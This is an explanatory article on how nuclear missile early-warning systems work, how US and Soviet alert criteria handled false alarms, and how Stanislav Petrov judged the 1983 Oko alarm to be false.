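# How Officers Recognised False Nuclear Warnings, and Whether Machines Could Do the Same

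## Missile warnings and the people who judge them

A missile early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects missile launches and reports them to the people who must decide whether an attack is under way. The United States completed its first radar chain for this purpose, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), in 1961 and began adding satellites in the 1970s (Cortino and Murphy 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). The Soviet Union put its first warning radars into service in 1970 and its Oko ("eye") satellites on combat duty in 1982 (Podvig 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*).

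Every warning of nuclear attack that missile warning systems have produced so far has been a false alarm, meaning a report of an attack when there is none. Several times since 1960, the duty officer, who is on shift to judge warnings and report them upward, rejected such a report because it did not fit what he knew of the world. On other occasions, officers held back from firing a nuclear weapon even though they seemed to have grounds, or even orders, to do so. Their reasoning depended first on what their instruments could detect, and when.

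### Infrared satellites and radars

A missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes of flight, and its hot exhaust gives off infrared light that satellites can detect. Fires and reflected sunlight are also sources of infrared light. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that designers reduce this background by using wavelengths of about 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres. Water vapour and carbon dioxide, which make up most of the exhaust, radiate strongly at these wavelengths. The same gases in the cold lower atmosphere absorb light at these wavelengths, and sunlight reflected off a low cloud has to cross this air twice, so little of it gets back to space. The air also hides the missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres, which takes most intercontinental missiles about one minute of a 25- to 30-minute flight.

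The American satellites of the Defense Support Program (DSP) spin once every ten seconds, sweeping a line of some 6,000 detectors across the Earth, each covering a patch about a kilometre wide. Onboard software removes the slowly changing part of the image and sends down every signal above a set threshold, real or false. Comparing each signal with the sweeps ten seconds earlier and later removes most of the false ones, because a missile usually moves to another patch between sweeps while a glint does not.

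The first Oko satellites could not pick out a missile against the Earth's surface, so Soviet designers placed them in long elliptical orbits that viewed the American missile fields nearly edge-on. A rising missile then appeared against black space. Each satellite held that position for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage took at least four of them. Satellites can produce false signals whether they view missiles against the Earth or against space. In a RAND scenario about a Russian satellite, the signal from a launch cannot at first be distinguished from that of a fire at a gas facility or sunlight on high cloud. Sunlight caused Oko's false warning in September 1983.

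A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes, so it can follow a missile after the fuel has run out. It also measures the missile's path more accurately than a satellite does, which helps officers estimate the size of an attack. But ordinary warning radars work along straight lines, so they cannot detect a missile on the far side of the planet until it rises above the horizon. The Soviet Union also built radars that bounced signals off the upper atmosphere to reach over the horizon, but Podvig writes that they played no significant role. Forden and colleagues estimate that Russian satellites would give warning minutes after a launch from the American missile fields, and tens of minutes before the missiles rose above the horizon of a Russian radar.

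Infrared satellites and radar rely on different physics, so one disturbance is unlikely to mislead both. Sunlight on a cloud can mislead a satellite, for example, but it returns no radar echo. Under a rule specialists call dual phenomenology, an attack should register on two kinds of sensor, normally infrared satellites and radar, before anyone treats the report as reliable. Soviet planners had this in mind in 1972, when they designed an integrated system with radars as a second layer behind the satellites.

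### Thirty minutes, or fewer

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, but submarines can fire from closer. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, calculated how much time each side would have left once both satellites and radars showed an attack. Geography favours the United States, whose radars are far forward, in places such as Greenland and Alaska, while Russia's are close to the targets they protect. American submarines can also fire from closer to Russia than Russian submarines do to the American coast.

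| Country under attack | Flight time, land-based missile | Flight time, submarine missile | Time left once satellites and radars both show the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 30 minutes | about 25 minutes | 20 to 25 minutes in most scenarios |
| Russia | about 30 minutes | about 15 minutes or less | 15 to 17 minutes, in some scenarios 10 |

The journalist Shipler (2022) quotes Podvig's view that radar warning comes too late to be a useful check on Russia's satellites, and objects that radar provided that check in 1983. The two positions are compatible if nobody intends to fire before radar can check the satellite warning. Podvig believes that Soviet planners did intend to wait for radar in peacetime, because they assumed that an attack would come only in a crisis, with time to raise the readiness of their forces beforehand.

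Procedure takes up much of the half hour. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) sets out the American steps. The system detects a missile within three minutes of launch. The people monitoring it then have three or four minutes to decide whether the warning is genuine and pass it on. Senior commanders then confer and brief the president in a minute or less. Launching a response also takes time. A 1975 RAND study, among the declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2019), a research organisation in Washington, estimated that Minuteman missiles would be high in the air about seven minutes after a president's decision. That leaves roughly a quarter of an hour for the commanders' conference, the president's deliberation and the sending of the order.

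The Union of Concerned Scientists estimates the president's share at 12 minutes at most and probably much less, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reports estimates of under 10. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. These figures all assume that the staff of the warning centres keep to their three or four minutes, which they have not always done. In two American false alarms they reportedly took eight minutes to sort through confusing data, and their superiors relieved them of duty for it.

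According to The Star's *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024), the United States can automate notices of short-range launches that threaten neither it nor its allies, but alerts about longer-range missiles or direct threats still go to human analysts.

### Firing on warning, or waiting

Launch on warning means firing in response to detected missiles, before any of them has landed. The alternative, riding out the attack, means waiting for nuclear detonations and then retaliating with whatever weapons have survived.

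The argument for firing early is that land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, where an attacker can destroy them. If their owner can launch them in time, an attacker gains little by striking first, and the owner has less reason to strike first for fear of losing them. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defense secretary, wrote in 1970 that the option of firing early made a Soviet attack on the Minuteman fields "relatively risky and unattractive".

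American officials have had doubts about launching missiles on warning of an attack since the missiles were new. A study for the US National Security Council from around 1960 pointed out that commanders can recall a bomber but not a missile, and its drafters thought it essential never to launch missiles on a false warning. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy, reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would not launch on warning while the two of them held office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived. Launch on warning still entered the US war plan in the late 1970s. In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive, William Odom of the National Security Council staff urged the administration to cancel the option because he did not trust the sensors to show whether American missiles were really under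 attack, but the administration kept it.

American officials prefer the phrase "launch under attack", which implies that several independent sensors have confirmed the attack first. The U.S. Department of Defense's *The Importance of the Nuclear Triad* describes plans both for absorbing a first strike and for launching under a confirmed attack, but says US policy is not to rely on launching under attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the phrase misleading because nobody can be certain of a nuclear attack until a warhead explodes. Russia appears to have a similar posture, and China is acquiring one. Erickson (2025), drawing on the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese forces, writes that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes.

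A false alarm is more dangerous under a policy of launch on warning than under a policy of waiting. A country that waits learns that the alarm was false when half an hour passes and nothing explodes. Under launch on warning, somebody has to recognise the error within minutes, and Podvig explains why that is hard. Engineers can foresee what an unauthorised launch attempt would look like and build locks against it, but a false warning sets off the same sequence of events as a real one, and everyone involved does exactly what they would do in a war. Once launched, the missiles cannot be made to self-destruct.

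The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts see nothing inherently dangerous in the option to launch promptly. They argue that a president can always choose to wait and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. This may well be true, but it depends on someone in the chain doubting the warning and passing that doubt on.

### Two kinds of refusal

Accounts of nuclear near misses often confuse two acts. One is judging a warning to be false. Stanislav Petrov did this at the Oko control centre in 1983, and American officers did it in October 1960 when the new BMEWS radar at Thule, in Greenland, signalled a missile attack. Whether missiles were on their way was a question of fact, and the answer would be clear within half an hour whatever the officers decided. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, but he controlled the report his superiors received.

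The other act is declining to fire when firing seems justified or ordered. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, officers on the Soviet submarine B-59 considered using a nuclear torpedo while American ships dropped explosive charges around them. The explosions were real, so spotting a faulty sensor could not have resolved the situation. The officers had to work out what the explosions meant and whether a nuclear weapon was the right response. According to a disputed account, missile crews on Okinawa received apparently valid launch orders the same month, and an officer there held back.

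The consequences of a mistake also differed. If Petrov had wrongly confirmed the attack, the general staff and the Soviet leader could still have decided against a launch, but nobody further up the chain of command could have stopped a wrong decision to fire aboard B-59.

### Four cues, and how evidence adds up

Four cues recur in these cases: a supposed attack that made no strategic sense, for instance because it involved far too few missiles to disarm the target country; sensors that disagreed, with one registering missiles where another registered none; a warning system so new that its operators expected faults; and the absence of confirmation that a real attack would have produced by then. Chatham House, a London policy institute, pieced together Petrov's reasons largely from his interviews. They included the small number of missiles, the lack of supporting data from radar or telescopes,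 and his knowledge that the authorities had rushed Oko into service.

Asking whether an attack makes strategic sense is a plausibility check. It tests the warning against what people know about the world, apart from the quality of the signal. Two quantities help in weighing this check against a computer that reports an attack with high confidence. The prior odds are how likely an attack is, compared with a false alarm, before anyone considers the details of the warning. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the attack is real than if the alarm is false. Multiplying the two gives the odds after taking the evidence into account.

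In a familiar medical example, one person in 1,000 has a certain disease, and a test detects 99 per cent of those who have it but also comes out positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, 10 are ill and nearly all of them test positive, but so do about 500 of the 9,990 who are well. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about one chance in 51 of being ill. In odds, the prior is 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 99 divided by 5, or about 20. Multiplying them gives roughly 1 to 50.

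A second test, equally good and independent of the first, would multiply the odds by 20 again, to about 2 to 5. Repeating the first test might add nothing if some harmless substance in the patient's blood causes a false positive every time. A missing symptom also changes the odds. If 90 per cent of ill people have a fever and only 10 per cent of healthy people do, finding no fever divides the odds by nine.

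The absence of expected signs can help people judge a missile warning, much as missing symptoms can help doctors make a diagnosis. In an article carried by The Star, the analyst William Alberque explained why nobody feared a nuclear attack when Russia struck near the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a ballistic missile in November 2024. He said this was because there was no sign of warheads moving, other forces preparing, or activity by the directorate that controls Russia's nuclear weapons.

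The prior probability of a missile attack is harder to estimate than that of a disease. Doctors can calculate a rate by counting patients, but there is no comparable count of real nuclear missile attacks. The probability also changes with politics. In September 1983, weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, officers in Moscow had more reason to believe in an American strike than they would have had ten years earlier or later. Podvig similarly argues that good relations cannot be trusted to discredit every false warning, because relations can worsen quickly and a severe enough accident changes the context by itself. Officers also cannot rely only on the record of past warnings. A policy of calling every warning false would have been right every time so far, but it would fail in a real attack.

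## What the formal alert criteria required

Alert criteria are the written or programmed conditions under which a signal counts as a warning. They settle beforehand what a duty officer must report, to whom and how fast. Governments keep most of these rules secret. The fullest public account of the American rules during the Cold War is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators whom the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked to investigate two false alerts in June 1980. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, issued more recent rules in 2011 as Strategic Instruction 534-16. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy in 2018, and its director went through it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning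 and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026). ("NUDET" is short for nuclear detonation.) STRATCOM may have replaced the instruction since 2011, but Hayes thinks its main design still holds.

### From sensor to command post

STRATCOM divides the work into three steps. Detection means picking out a missile launch or a nuclear explosion from background noise such as the aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means using location, heading and similar data to work out whether the event threatens the United States or its allies. Notification means sending the result to the command centres by computer or voice. STRATCOM accepts that all three steps will produce some false reports. It can adjust the rate only by changing how well the system performs, and it can never bring the rate to zero.

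A missile counts as a threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or American forces, interests or allies anywhere. Planned American and Canadian launches have a separate category.

In 1980 the process began when a satellite detected a heat source and the system compared it with the infrared signatures of Soviet missiles it had observed before. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming the staff with irrelevant signals, a balance Hart and Goldwater called "a continuing problem".

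The results went to four command posts. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, assessed the warning. Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The National Military Command Center at the Pentagon served the president and the defense secretary, and the fourth post was its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data straight to all four posts. NORAD also sent the other posts its own analysis of that data, so an officer at the Pentagon could compare the two. The other radars, including BMEWS, reported only to NORAD, so the other posts saw only what NORAD passed on.

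### Three conferences

The four posts had to confer by telephone about any sign of a threat, or even ambiguous data. There were three kinds of formal conference, each involving more senior people than the one before.

| Conference | Who took part | What ended it | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display | Duty officers at the four command posts | NORAD's commander judged that the data showed a threat, or that they did not | 1,544 routine and 78 on possible threats in 1979; 2,159 and 69 in the first half of 1980 |
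| Threat Assessment | More senior officers as well, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | NORAD found no threat, or its assessment moved the matter up to the next conference | Four in 1979 and 1980 |
| Missile Attack | All senior personnel, including the president | No higher conference existed | None up to October 1980 |

Most display conferences were routine. The posts held some only because technicians had moved or reconfigured a sensor, which could cause odd readings. But in those eighteen months they also discussed 147 possible threats to North America, about one every four days, and none was an attack. These figures exclude errors inside the computers and communications equipment. Nobody kept records of those before June 1980, and NORAD's spokesmen could only estimate that they happened two or three times a year.

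A Threat Assessment Conference was meant to establish what the threat was and to order first steps to protect the forces, such as preparing aircraft for take-off. The four cases had different causes. In October 1979 a radar on the Oregon coast mistook a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit for a submarine missile. In November somebody accidentally introduced simulated attack data into NORAD's computers. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired real submarine missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. In June the cause was a faulty chip.

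In the March case, one missile's fan, the area where it might land, took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the staff ended the conference after five minutes, once they had worked out that the missiles would come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. William Odom, the White House aide who wanted launch on warning cancelled, joined the call within a minute. He thought the officers might have avoided the conference but that calling it was prudent.

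The president did not join a Threat Assessment Conference. A White House table from February 1977, published by the National Security Archive, lists the communications duty officer as joining that call and marks the president's column "Not Applicable". For a Missile Attack Conference, the switchboard would have notified the national security adviser or a deputy, and connected the president when the senior participant asked. The table also lists a separate call, NUCFLASH, for an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained missile launch.

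### What "high confidence" meant

The warning centres had a few minutes to judge an alert, and within that time NORAD's commander reported no, medium or high confidence in it. Under the 1977 table, a medium or high assessment moved a Threat Assessment Conference "immediately" to a Missile Attack Conference, so the commander's assessment alone could bring in the president.

Officers did not always follow the rules this literally. During the false alarm of October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Odom at home at four in the morning. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) recounts that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a NUCFLASH call, which would have brought in the national security adviser, the defense secretary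 and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered the call but did not make it, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing.

Odom kept hearing NORAD say "we have high confidence in the system". That may have been true, since the radar had picked up a real object, but confidence that the equipment is working is different from confidence that an attack is under way. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported an accurate track with high confidence, but that object was also a piece of space debris.

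The record of 9 November 1979, when simulated data filled NORAD's screens with missiles, is harder to reconcile with the rule. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memorandum that Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that officials at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds, that the conference judged the threat spurious in under six minutes, and that a Missile Attack Conference was therefore unnecessary. According to a headline on the National Security Archive's website, however, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. If NORAD did report that, the 1977 table required an immediate Missile Attack Conference, and none was held. Brown's account is more detailed, but he was reassuring the president about a system he was responsible for.

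### The second sensor as a rule

Dual phenomenology was part of the American procedure itself. Hart and Goldwater called it a "fundamental and critical design feature" and described the order in which sensors should report a combined attack from land and sea. Satellites would detect the launches first. Pave Paws would detect the submarine missiles within minutes, and BMEWS the land-based missiles several minutes later. PARCS, a radar in North Dakota that detected warheads near the end of their flight, would report last.

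The rule had an exception. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) reported that "no significant action" followed a satellite detection until another source had verified it, unless the evidence from a single source was early and substantial. How much evidence counted as substantial is not public. The exception makes military sense, since submarine missiles might destroy radars and command posts before a second sensor could report. But it also means that the rule could be set aside for what looked like a large, sudden attack, when a mistake would do the most harm.

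By 2011 STRATCOM was measuring its readiness against the rule. The command defines warning coverage as the ability to detect launches with both infrared sensors and radar. Each type of sensor is rated green if it covers at least 75 per cent of a threat area, yellow if it covers from 25 up to 75 per cent, and red below that. Commanders can therefore see in advance where they would have only one kind of evidence. The rule does not protect against an event that misleads both kinds of sensor.

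The American rules already included one of the four cues, the second sensor, so officers did not supply all of the context. The officer in October 1979 wanted a second radar, which is a weaker check than a different type of sensor because both radars would track the same falling rocket body. He also waited until the predicted impact time had passed. Neither step was in the rule that, by Odom's account, called for a NUCFLASH conference.

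Knowing the expected order of the reports also helped. In June 1978 PARCS alone produced a warning because of a computer error, and the staff closed the Threat Assessment Conference after seven minutes. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, remarked that an attack had seemed very unlikely "from the beginning", because PARCS should have been among the last systems to detect one.

### Lower bars for smaller steps

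The evidence an officer needed depended on the action he was considering. Until the summer of 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack. On 3 June he sent them to their aircraft to start engines when his screen showed two submarine missiles, although NORAD told him it had no sign of any launch. The senators defended this as "a prudent step", since bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape and crews can switch their engines off. The National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications* records that SAC then changed its rule and waited for medium or high confidence from NORAD, or data directly from the sensors, before acting.

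The procedure could also trigger small steps when nobody believed in the threat. On the same night, after every command post had concluded that the data were false, the Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew. Calling the conference set off the usual protective measures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

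The 2011 STRATCOM instruction sets different standards for different kinds of missile. Warning of a strategic attack on North America must be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous", because there is little room for error. Theatre warning covers shorter-range missiles aimed at forces or allies in one region, which may land within a few minutes. For these, commanders have adopted "assured" warning. The term refers to getting a report out quickly, not to certainty about the missile, and STRATCOM accepts a greater likelihood of false reports in return.

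Theatre crews do have one safeguard against sending a report by accident. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile message, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war the site commander may reduce this to one. Because the same person takes both actions, the second is not an independent check, and removing it mainly raises the risk of an accidental release. Hayes is more concerned that theatre and strategic warning use the same infrared satellites and ground stations, so a fault in the shared equipment could mislead both. Such a fault would matter most in a regional war, when theatre crews would be working under the one-action rule.

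Hayes also objects to STRATCOM's constant demand that strategic information be "unambiguous". In practice information is usually degraded, and he calls a system designed on the opposite assumption "likely often misleading if not delusional". STRATCOM partly supports his point by conceding in its own definitions that anomalous reports can never be eliminated. Under these rules, the person who picks the confidence level has to deal with the ambiguity.

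### The Soviet chain of command

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how the Soviet Oko system automatically processed satellite data and attached a threat level to the alarm, such as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". By Petrov's account, it also rated how reliable the warning was. Operators could look at the satellite picture themselves, but the system issued the alarm without waiting for them to do so.

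The command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff ranked above the satellite centre at Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow. In principle, each assessed a warning before the next one acted on it. But *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, explains that once the number of signs of attack passed a certain minimum, the system might send the alarm to the top without confirmation, and the duty officers would assess it afterwards. This seems to have happened in September 1983, when the alarm apparently reached the General Staff automatically and Petrov's report that it was false followed by the same route.

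If the General Staff accepted a warning, its duty officer would set up a conference call among the political and military leaders. Podvig believes the call had to include the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and thinks it almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone. At this point the leaders could only issue a preliminary command. In peacetime the Soviet system physically could not carry a launch order to the missiles until this command connected it. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, the leaders could choose not to respond, for instance if they thought a single explosion was an accident.

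The 2001 chapter adds a requirement similar to the American one. The Soviet leadership could not transmit a launch order without a "missile attack" signal, which required radar to confirm what the satellites had detected. Radar alone could also be enough, because the satellites did not cover every launch area, but then the criteria were probably stricter and the tracking time longer. A Soviet first strike would have set off no such signal, so the leader and the defence minister would have had to order staff to create one by hand, which made it hard for one man to start a war.

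Staff did not always obey the system's orders. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that one division-level centre put its unit on alert and all the others recognised the order as a mistake.

### Podvig and Blair on launching early

The danger of an Oko alarm depends on whether Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions before retaliating. Podvig argues that a high-level commission considered launch on warning in the late 1960s, but that the Soviet Union chose to ride out an attack instead. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and even with satellites, Soviet leaders would have had very little time to decide. Planners also needed few launchers to survive. One Soviet document estimated that about 15 per cent of mobile launchers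 would survive an attack and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the policy began to change to what Podvig calls launch from under attack, which meant firing the remaining missiles after the first warheads had exploded but while others were still arriving.

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, took the opposite view in *Mad Fiction* (2014). He argued that neither side could risk waiting out an attack before retaliating, because a few warheads might kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces. In his account, the Soviet Union followed the United States in adopting launch on warning, relying on satellites and radars. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* supports this account and describes a Russian system ready to obtain permission to fire within ten minutes.

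The 2001 chapter offers Blair little independent support. It names launch on warning among the main Soviet options, but its notes credit an earlier book by Blair as the most complete description available. Podvig's later account draws on the work of the Soviet command specialist Valery Yarynich, on Soviet documents and on an interview with Gennady Khromov about the history of Soviet strategic forces. Blair's piece is a book review and gives no source for this claim, though he wrote about the subject at length elsewhere. For 1983, Podvig's case is better documented. He concedes, however, that the Soviet system would technically have allowed a launch on warning alone, so the dispute is about whether frightened leaders would have used that option. If Podvig is right, a false alarm that everyone believed would only have brought the missiles to readiness, whereas on Blair's view it could have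 led to a launch.

Russia's published doctrine has since moved towards Blair's description. In the 2020 version, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that such statements are partly meant to keep an attacker guessing, and that the basic procedure has not changed. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) wrote that Russia decides on a launch only after receiving data from its ground radars.

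### What the criteria counted

In both countries the formal criteria dealt with things that a sensor or a computer could measure:

- the strength and character of the signal, such as how closely a heat source resembled a known missile;
- the trajectory, and whether it ended in territory the system was protecting;
- the number of missiles, which on the Soviet side also helped decide whether the alarm went up automatically;
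- a report from a second type of sensor, with the exceptions already described.

Other questions had no place in the published rules, and officers had to answer them for themselves:

- motive, meaning why an enemy would attack at all, and why with this many missiles;
- politics, including whether a crisis had come first;
- the pattern of the reports, which in June 1980 gave the game away because the numbers changed at random and differed from one command post to the next;
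- the age and record of the equipment. STRATCOM's ratings cover whether a sensor is working and how much it can see, while Soviet operators knew from experience that their warning system was unreliable and discounted its alarms accordingly.

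## Petrov's decision in September 1983

Stanislav Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel at the Serpukhov-15 satellite centre. He was deputy head of a department there and spent most of his time refining the warning system's software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). On the night of 25 September 1983 he was standing in for a friend as duty officer, he told Libak in *Nuclear War* (2004), an interview for the Danish newspaper Weekendavisen. He had written the technical staff's instructions himself.

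### From one missile to five

The alarm went off at about half past midnight, according to Lebedev's *The Man Who Saved the World Finally Recognized* (2004). A siren sounded and a red panel lit up with the word "launch". The computer reported one missile leaving an American base. In a 2013 BBC interview, *Stanislav Petrov*, Petrov recalled that the alert's reliability was rated "highest".

Petrov sat behind glass on a floor above the operations room. Between 100 and 120 people were on shift, and many of them left their seats and looked up at him. He told David Hoffman in a 1999 Washington Post interview that they were in a state of shock for 15 seconds, a remark Peace Magazine printed with *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* by Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001). He then shouted into an intercom for everyone to sit down and get on with their work, as he recalled in a Knight Ridder interview that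 the Sun Journal carried in December 2004.

About a minute after the first siren, a second went off. The system then reported three more launches, and the panel changed from "launch" to "missile strike". The computer identified all five as Minuteman missiles.

The procedure required the crew to check the system itself. Petrov told Moscow News in 2004 that they went through 30 levels one after another, and that all were reported correct. The Register's *30 years on* quotes this passage. Meanwhile, the specialists watching the satellite picture on monitors told him they could see no missile. Petrov had often watched American test and space launches on the same screens, and knew that a rising missile appeared as a bright, funnel-shaped blip that grew longer until it disappeared behind the curve of the Earth.

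Petrov picked up the direct line to the command post of the early-warning system, about 100 kilometres away. The duty officer there already had the alert. Petrov said that this was insane, and the officer told him to take it easy and do his job. Petrov then reported a false alarm. In the BBC interview he described this as a call to army headquarters to report a system malfunction. According to the Washington Post, less than five minutes had passed since the alert began.

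After that he could only wait. Twenty-three minutes later he realised that nothing had happened, and that he would already have known if the strike had been real. Senior commanders arrived within about an hour.

### Sunlight on high cloud

The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was close to the highest point of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, then the main American missile field, and on into space would have pointed straight at the sun when the siren went off.

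Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but when the sun, a cloud and a satellite line up at a shallow angle, the cloud can reflect many times more light towards the satellite. This can happen near the autumn equinox, which had fallen a few days earlier. If the clouds over Malmstrom were also very high, the reflected light passed through less air, so the atmosphere absorbed less of it. Oko's edge-on view normally suppressed reflections, but on this night it strengthened them. Separate clouds reflected the sun one after another, which would explain why Oko reported the launches one at a time.

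The three researchers call this a "guess" because they had no access to the Soviet data. But it agrees with what Petrov learned from the official inquiry, and with the Soviet decision a year later to post another satellite with a different viewing angle. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the alignment may have been the first since the system became operational the year before. If so, no operator could have encountered it earlier.

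The 30 checks found nothing because the satellite had detected real light and the equipment was passing it on correctly. The software was supposed to filter out reflections but failed to, and checking whether each component was working could not have exposed that error.

### What he told his superiors

The evidence that Petrov called to report a false alarm is much stronger than the evidence for the version often given in popular accounts, that he kept the alarm to himself. He described the call to Libak, Lebedev, Knight Ridder and the BBC. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces and hurried to the centre after the alarm, told Lebedev that Petrov had informed all the command posts that the launch report was false. The Register, however, writes that Petrov "didn't make the call", and Forden writes that he refused to pass the alert on. The BBC's article opens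 with the popular version and then describes the call. Petrov did withhold confirmation of an attack, and he probably had that in mind when he told the BBC that nobody would have objected if he had sent his "report" up the chain.

Petrov could not have kept the alarm inside the bunker by saying nothing. By his account to Libak, the next command post had received it automatically. It is less certain whether it had also reached the General Staff. Hoffman reports that it had. Forden and two colleagues called it possible in 2000, because Petrov's account suggested that the General Staff were calling him for more information. Podvig, one of the colleagues, was firmer when he told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that any launch alert moved up the chain automatically.

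PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical account from a Russian research organisation, describes the rule differently. The duty officer had to report an alarm to the main warning centre, whose staff would analyse it and check it against other sensors, so judging the alarm was not Petrov's job. Both descriptions can be true if the automatic signal and the telephone report were sent in parallel. Petrov's superiors would then already have had the computer's alarm, and his call would have given them a reason to doubt it.

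People disagree about how much depended on Petrov's decision. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press in 2015 that the leadership would have waited for radar in any case (*32 years ago, this man saved the world*, Times of Israel).

### The reasons he gave

Petrov explained himself many times between 1999 and 2015, and the explanations vary. These are the reasons, with the interviews in which they appear.

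- Five missiles were too few. This is the reason he gave most often. He told Lebedev that five missiles would not wipe out the Soviet Union and that the Americans had a thousand ready to fire. He told Knight Ridder that five did not fit his training, which had taught him to expect hundreds. The reason does not appear in the BBC's article.
- An attack would have been suicidal. He told Libak that the Americans knew a strike would cost them at least half their population, and that he thought them militant but not suicidal.
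- All the missiles came from one base. He gave this argument to Moscow News in 2004, and added that a computer is by definition brainless.
- The operators saw nothing. Libak presents this as what made him seriously doubt the computer. He repeated it to the BBC, and pointed out that the operators were only a support service and that the protocol told him to decide by the computer's readings.
- The system was new and had flaws. This comes from the Washington Post interview of 1999. He also described the system to Libak as still "raw".
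- The alert was too clean. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 security levels, and that he doubted whether this was possible in the circumstances.
- Radar had not confirmed the launches. He told the Associated Press in 2015 that he trusted the ground radars more than the satellites.
- He had "a funny feeling" in his gut. This is also from the Washington Post interview.
- He did not want to start a third world war. He said so to Lebedev in 2004, and to Time magazine in 2015 for Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*. In the same year he told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about it.

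Petrov never claimed to have been certain that the warning was false. He told the BBC, the Associated Press and Time that the odds of a real attack had been 50-50, and told Knight Ridder that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure of a false alarm.

If Petrov meant 50-50 literally, his reasons had not settled whether an attack was under way, and something else must have tipped him towards calling the alarm false. Fear of starting a war would be enough, since an officer who thinks an attack as likely as not may still prefer the mistake that leaves his superiors time to find out more. His contradictory statements about that fear in 2015 therefore matter. But people often say "50-50" when they only mean they were unsure, and he may have been describing the first moments of the alarm, before he had heard from the operators.

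### The reasons against the clock

A reason can only have influenced Petrov if he had it before he made his call. The table compares what happened that night with what a real attack would have shown. The times are approximate, and the last one is the sum of the five minutes before his call and the 23-minute wait after it.

| Minutes after the first alarm | In the bunker | In a real attack |
|---|---|---|
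| 0 | Siren, one launch, "launch" on the panel | Missile about a minute into its flight, with a bright trail on the monitors |
| 1 to 5 | Four more launches, "missile strike", system checks, operators see nothing | More trails on the monitors |
| Under 5 | Petrov reports a false alarm | Nothing yet on ground radar |
| About 15 | Ground radar still shows nothing | Missiles begin to rise above the radar horizon |
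| About 28 | Petrov concludes that there was no attack | First warheads about to land |

Most of the reasons pass this test. Petrov knew before the shift began that the system was new, and he had long had an idea of what an American attack would look like. The absence of trails was apparent within the first few minutes. He also had the count of five missiles by then, although he could not know that it would stop there.

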